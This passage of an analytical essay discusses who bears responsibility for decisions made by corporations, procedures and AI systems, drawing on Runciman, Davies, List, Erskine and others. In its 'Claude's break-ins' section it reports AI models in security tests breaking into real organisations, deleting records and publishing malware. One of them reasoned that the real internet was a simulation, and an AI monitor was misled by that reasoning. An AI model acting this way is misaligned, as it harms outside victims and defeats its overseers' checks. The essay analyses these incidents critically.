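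However, the database counts emissions from burning a company's products as well as from its own operations. When a commuter in Leeds burns a tank of petrol, the database attributes all the carbon to the oil company. Runciman allows for this when he says that the companies are "more often indirectly" responsible. The commuter and the company both cause the emissions, so this attribution doesn't show how much either is to blame.

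The other complication is that states own many of these corporations. Irish Examiner's *Only 32 fossil fuel firms account for half of world's CO2 emissions* reports that 17 of the 20 largest emitters in 2024 were state-owned, with Saudi Aramco the largest of them and ExxonMobil the largest investor-owned emitter. *32 Fossil Fuel Companies Responsible for Half of Global CO2 Emissions* attributes 57 per cent of that year's fossil carbon dioxide to state-controlled companies. Even so, most of the lawsuits so far have been against Western oil majors, according to Eco-Business' *Asian state-owned companies dominate global carbon emissions*.

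Runciman argues for rewiring corporations rather than changing people's habits. He says that people find it hard even to put their recycling in the right bins, whereas changing 100 companies is "just very, very political" and would require taxation. He is right that one rule for carmakers can do more than millions of private resolutions. But because so much of the carbon comes from customers, rewiring an oil company works largely by changing what commuters drive, which changes their habits without having to persuade them first.

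The state-owned firms are a bigger problem for him. Lewis suggested that companies bend towards incentives as flowers bend towards sunlight, and a government can tax a private oil company until it changes its behaviour. But when the government owns the company, it has to act against its own income. Most of the biggest emitters are state-owned, so the "just" in "just very, very political" understates the difficulty.

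### Davies's accountability sinks

In 1999, staff of the Dutch airline KLM killed 440 squirrels in a shredder at Schiphol airport because the animals had arrived from Beijing without the right papers. They were following instructions, and presumably few of them thought it was a good idea. Runciman could say that the airline had no conscience, but the economist Dan Davies explains this kind of outcome differently.

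In *The unaccountability machine*, Davies (2024) describes what he calls an accountability sink. An organisation hands a decision over to a rule book or a standard procedure, and when the result is bad, nobody can trace the mistake to its source. The staff who apply the rule can't change it, and those who could change it never meet the people it hurts. Davies starts from a view close to Runciman's, since he draws on Stafford Beer, a management theorist who argued in the 1950s that organisations are artificial intelligences whose decisions can differ from their members' intentions. But Runciman thinks the agent itself lacks something that may be impossible to add, whereas Davies thinks the link between the decision and the people who could correct it has broken. In his view, an organisation can often repair that link, for example by giving a named manager the power to overrule the procedure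 and the duty to explain herself if she doesn't.

Davies seems to explain the squirrel case better. The staff had consciences, but the procedure gave them no opportunity to use them. His account also fits Pettit's employees, each of whom can truthfully say that she opposed losing the pay rise. It works less well for climate change, where people have known for decades who sells the oil and what burning it does. An oil company's directors can hear the complaints and keep drilling because it is profitable.

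Talk of artificial agents can also draw attention away from the people responsible for a decision. Houser (2026) makes this charge against AI companies in *The Other AIs*, arguing that the more people discuss what the technology might decide to do, the less they discuss what its makers are choosing to do now. The joke "fired by ChatGPT" similarly obscures the responsibility of four directors on a company's board.

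### Elon Musk and the algorithm

Lewis's counterexample to Runciman was Elon Musk, who she said had been adjusting Twitter's algorithm. He changed it so that replies from people who paid him $8 a month appeared higher up. If she is right, users who blamed Musk for what they saw had identified a real human decision-maker, rather than imagining one for comfort.

Runciman did not answer her point about the algorithm directly. Later in the conversation, he said that technology companies usually start under founders who break rules, then acquire investors and a board, and end up with a dull chief executive, as Apple did when Tim Cook followed Steve Jobs. He was less sure about Musk, whose fortune had risen in a single day by more than he had paid for Twitter, thanks to Tesla's share price. Runciman said Musk might prove the exception and go on running his companies "like a personal fiefdom".

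Musk's power over Twitter depended on a corporate structure. He bought the whole company and took it off the stock market, so no independent board could stop him. Runciman could fairly cite this to support his view that structures matter as much as clever men. But it doesn't reduce Musk's responsibility, because he chose that structure and used it.

Tesla is different because it still has public shareholders who can vote. In November 2025 they approved a pay package for Musk that could be worth about $1 trillion. They voted for what looks like a fiefdom, so they would find it hard to say afterwards that they had no part in what he did with the company.

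## An AI system's decision: the machine, its users or its makers

Runciman advises letting AI systems supply answers while people make the decisions. He thinks people can hand over complex choices "without abdicating personal responsibility", a phrase the Observer quotes in its review of *The Handover*. A doctor might ask a program which of two drugs is more likely to work and then choose one herself. If the patient's notes record an allergy to the drug she prescribes, she can't blame the program.

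### Better answers, worse accountability

According to Runciman, giving AIs more political power would get governments better answers but make decisions less accountable. Eagleton reports that the book lists "inhumanity" as another drawback. The alternative is to involve the public more, which would make decisions more accountable and humane but bring "worse answers".

This assumes that answers can improve while accountability declines, which is doubtful. From 2015 the Australian government used an automated scheme, Robodebt, to work out who had received too much in benefits. It estimated people's fortnightly earnings by averaging their annual income, and raised about A$1.7 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. Anyone who disputed a debt had to prove the calculation wrong, often with payslips from years before. Officials who had to justify each debt would probably have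 found the mistake much sooner. Runciman's trade-off is more plausible for a question like next winter's demand for electricity, because the answer gets checked even if nobody complains.

In the New Yorker, Gideon Lewis-Kraus objects that there is no clear line between an answer and a decision. Suppose the doctor's program recommends a drug for each of 500 patients, and she accepts every recommendation within ten seconds. It is hard to say that she decided much. She may also be right to accept the recommendations. If the program makes fewer mistakes than she does, overruling it will harm patients, so the better its answers become, the less reason she has to decide for herself. Under Runciman's rule, she still takes the blame for these choices, even though it would have been foolish to change them.

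The rule still has some use, because somebody has to choose the question. If a hospital manager asks a program which patients should lose their beds, she has already decided that some of them should. Open Letters Review quotes Runciman's worry that those who control the machines will use "the computer says not" to silence everyone else. That would make the program an accountability sink in Davies's sense.

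Lewis-Kraus also points out that people can appeal to a state through the humans who run it, but may have no such route with an AI. If the Home Office refuses a man a visa, he can write to his MP, and a minister can overrule the refusal. If software refuses the visa, he needs an official with the power to overrule it and the time to read his letter. A government can employ such an official, but the salary uses up some of the money the software was meant to save.

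### A robot without qualms

A government may want to give up the decision to use nuclear weapons. In a game of chicken, two drivers race towards each other, and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws his steering wheel out of the window has an advantage, because the other driver knows that only she can prevent a crash. A government that puts a robot at the nuclear button, in Runciman's example, gains the same advantage. In the Lewis and Runciman conversation, he says that China and America are already in an arms race based on this idea, with a possible confrontation over Taiwan in mind.

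The advantage may be smaller than he suggests. Suppose an attacker would gain 1 by seizing an island and lose 20 if its opponent retaliated. If the attacker puts the chance of retaliation at one half, the expected value of an attack is (0.5 × 1) − (0.5 × 20) = −9.5. The attacker expects to gain only if that chance is below 1 in 21. A government whose officers will probably obey therefore gains almost nothing by replacing them with a machine.

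A state gains much more from giving a robot control of its missiles if its officers would almost certainly refuse to launch them, for instance because a launch would lead to their own country's destruction. The robot then makes the threat believable. But this is also when everyone else has most reason to want a human who might refuse. In September 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, received a satellite warning of incoming American missiles and correctly reported it as a false alarm.

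Because an officer can refuse to launch, he can also be blamed for launching. If he acts on a false warning, survivors can say that he should have doubted it. They can't say this of a machine that can't doubt, so a government that replaces the officer with such a machine also removes the person they would have blamed.

However, the officials who installed the machine can still be blamed. They could say that they only wanted to deter an attack and never expected a launch. By Weber's standard this is a poor excuse, since a launch was foreseeable and they installed the machine precisely so that nobody could refuse to carry one out. Runciman's own remedy also involves them, since he told Lewis that voters should both keep Donald Trump out of office and change the infrastructure behind the button. He put little faith in scruples alone. When Lewis described hiding the launch code in a bodyguard's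 heart, he asked whether she thought Trump wouldn't cut it out.

Responsibility is less clear for an officer in the field. The philosopher Robert Sparrow, whom List quotes, argues that autonomous weapons are unfair either to their victims, if nobody is held responsible for the deaths, or to the officer, if he is held responsible for a weapon he could not control. Blaming the people who chose the weapon avoids part of this dilemma. Elke Schwarz argues in *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI* (Ethics & International Affairs, 2026) that responsibility in warfare remains human, and that people should ask whether what they are doing now is likely to lead to a more violent future. Ministers and manufacturers should ask this long before any officer has to give an order.

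In a game of chicken, a driver can press the other to swerve by visibly throwing away the steering wheel. Governments have resisted applying this logic to nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use them. The statement is easy to break and hard to verify, but two governments trying to make their responses look as automatic as possible would not have made it.

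### Claude's break-ins

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that three of its Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations during security tests. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), the company had reviewed more than 141,000 test runs after OpenAI reported a similar incident. It later found a fourth case. Runciman does not appear to have commented on these incidents, but they test his claim well because the models acted for many hours without a human approving each step.

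In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September, Anthropic explains that each test asked a model to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of information. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a configuration error in an outside partner's test environment had left the connection open.

The models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional one. The model copied user data and deleted records. An internal research model broke into one company's system but stopped when it realised the system was real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked outsiders after being unable to abort its task. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository, and 15 real systems installed it.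 The model then got into a security company's database.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the software on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". The model then argued that the internet it had reached was a simulation, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026. Anthropic's researchers later reran the model from points in the transcript with stronger evidence that its surroundings were real. It acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

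A conscience has to restrain as well as judge, and Mythos 5 seems only to have judged, though people with consciences also talk themselves out of using them. The research model held back, but it continued its attack in most of the reruns, so its restraint may have been luck. A model's written reasoning does not always match what is going on inside it, and Anthropic's own researchers disagreed about what it means for a model to believe something. The incidents fit Runciman's view that these machines have no conscience, but they make his "probably for ever" look rash. In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

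That difference also matters to whether the company is to blame, because Anthropic decides how to train its models. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of which practised on tasks that were impossible for a legitimate reason, where the only way to earn a reward was to accept failure. Employees found the version without these exercises much more usable, and Anthropic chose that one. It now thinks this choice was a mistake that probably contributed to the model's behaviour.

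Anthropic also failed to specify in its prompts which systems were off limits. It admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment, and that its monitoring had missed tests, especially those of outside partners. At first it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a model failure, because the models had said they believed they were in a simulation. By September it had withdrawn that judgement and conceded that it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude said about its own beliefs.

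No model could have reached a real company without the open connection, but the connection doesn't explain why one model stopped and another did not. The models caused the harm, and a human tester who did what Mythos 5 did would deserve blame for it. Still, most of the responsibility seems to be Anthropic's, because it chose the training, wrote the prompts, ran the models without their usual safeguards and failed to check that the environment was sealed. Its partner, Irregular, shares the blame for the connection. Anthropic promised in July to approach the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone", which is not an admission of guilt. Nearly all of this evidence comes from Anthropic, though it has agreed to let METR, an independent evaluator, question its staff and read its transcripts.

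### Code, users and makers

In Anthropic's tests the maker was also the user, so nobody had to choose between them, but usually they are different. Quiggin (2026), in *We don't need to panic about AI*, discusses an AI agent that breached security at Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. Nobody blamed the computers when outages at the telephone companies Telstra and Optus cut people off from the emergency number, and Quiggin, an economist, thinks AI agents should be treated the same way. If someone types "find Australian medicine statistics" and the program breaks into a website, Quiggin thinks either that person or the company behind the program made a mistake and should pay. If nobody can tell which, each should be liable for the full amount, and they can divide the cost between them.

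This is good for the victim. If the damage comes to A$1 million and the user has A$5,000, the victim can collect the rest from the company. But it seems harsh on the user, who asked for some statistics. Quiggin also assumes somebody must have made a mistake, whereas a careful user and a careful company could still produce a harmful result. He himself says nobody can work out why a large model acted as it did by inspecting its hundreds of billions of parameters. His better argument is that companies that have to pay for the damage can be expected to ask what could go wrong before they release an agent, and to remove abilities such as logging in with passwords or making payments.

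The security expert Bruce Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders argue that whoever deploys an AI agent should be responsible for what it does. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, they discuss a German ruling that made Google liable for errors in its AI-written summaries. A company that hired people to write the summaries would be liable for their errors, and they see no reason why using software should excuse it. If it did, firms would have a reason to replace doctors and lawyers with AI to escape responsibility. This argument fits Google, which both made and used the software, better than it fits a small shop that buys an agent it can't examine.

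The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and makes its manufacturer liable for defects, even without proof of negligence. It covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026. But only individuals can claim under it, so it would not have helped the companies that Claude broke into.

### Could the machine itself be responsible?

List takes more seriously the possibility of a harm for which no human is to blame, because none intended, foresaw or controlled it. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. List borrows Johannes Himmelreich's definition, under which a gap exists when something that can act but cannot bear responsibility does harm, nobody else is fully responsible, and a human who had done the same thing would have been responsible. The Mythos 5 incident meets the first and third conditions but probably not the second, given how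 much Anthropic could have done differently. A gap is more likely when everyone has taken reasonable care. List does not accept unpredictability alone as an excuse, and he seems right, since a company that releases a product it knows is unpredictable has chosen to take that risk.

Runciman denies that responsibility for an AI system must always come back to its makers. Parents help to shape their children, but they are not normally responsible for what those children do as adults. The analogy is weak for current AI, because Anthropic can run a model through thousands of tests, retrain it and withdraw it from the market, and parents have no such control over an adult child.

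List thinks an AI system could itself be responsible if it could judge right and wrong and respond appropriately to those judgements, had the information it needed to judge, and had control over its choice. These conditions are close to Pettit's for companies, and List sees no reason in principle why electronic hardware couldn't meet them. Mythos 5 fails at least the requirement to respond appropriately. It also had poor information, because it had been told it was offline, but it explained away much of the evidence that it wasn't.

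List would therefore permit autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if they meet the conditions or if a legal representative takes full responsibility for them. Where no system qualifies, he suggests making owners or operators pay for any harm, even if they were not at fault. He also supports an "ethical black box", which would record a machine's internal state, like an aircraft's flight recorder. Anthropic's tests show that such records need careful handling. One of its AI monitors flagged about half of Mythos 5's actions when it could not read the model's reasoning, but only about 1 per cent when it could, because the reasoning led it to conclude that everything was simulated. Accountability requires an explanation, but an investigator also needs a record of what the machine did.

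Erskine (2024), in *AI and the future of IR*, sets a different test. She distinguishes three kinds of moral agent, which are human beings, institutions such as states and companies, and "synthetic" agents, which did not yet exist when she wrote. A moral agent can have duties and deserve blame. Institutions qualify because they can deliberate, reflect on what they have done and change their rules. A machine would need what she calls reflexive autonomy, the ability to evaluate and revise the code that guides it and to act for reasons of its own. The Phalanx, a naval weapon that can find and fire at targets without human help, lacks this autonomy. Erskine regards such machines as tools of the people and states that use them.

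Erskine's view directly challenges Runciman's grouping, since she thinks a state can be to blame for a war but an AI weapon can't. But her test may be too strict. People can't rewrite their own brains, and she accepts that humans are moral agents despite their limited reasoning and independence. If changing one's plans in response to a moral reason were enough, the research model that stopped its attack would have come close, at least on that occasion. Its lack of reliability seems a better reason to deny that it is a moral agent.

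Erskine also worries that people treat machines as moral beings too soon. She describes the trial of a mine-clearing robot, shaped like a stick insect, that lost a leg each time it blew up a mine and kept crawling on the rest. When it had one leg left, the colonel in charge called the test inhumane and stopped it. If soldiers can pity such a machine, they may also blame it and overlook whoever sent it into the minefield.

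In 2026 President Javier Milei of Argentina proposed letting AI agents own and manage companies and bear responsibility for them. Marginal Revolution's *Capitalizing untethered AI agents* (2026) reports the historian Yuval Noah Harari's reply that an AI agent has neither money to lose nor a body to lock up. Thurlow made nearly the same complaint about corporations, and part of the answer is the same, because an agent that owned a company would have money for a court to take. List would go further and require assets or insurance. Assets or insurance could compensate victims but might not deter the agent, since it is unclear that losing money would matter to it. It would matter to a human investor, but limited liability would limit her loss to what she had put in, however much the agent's risk-taking harmed other people.
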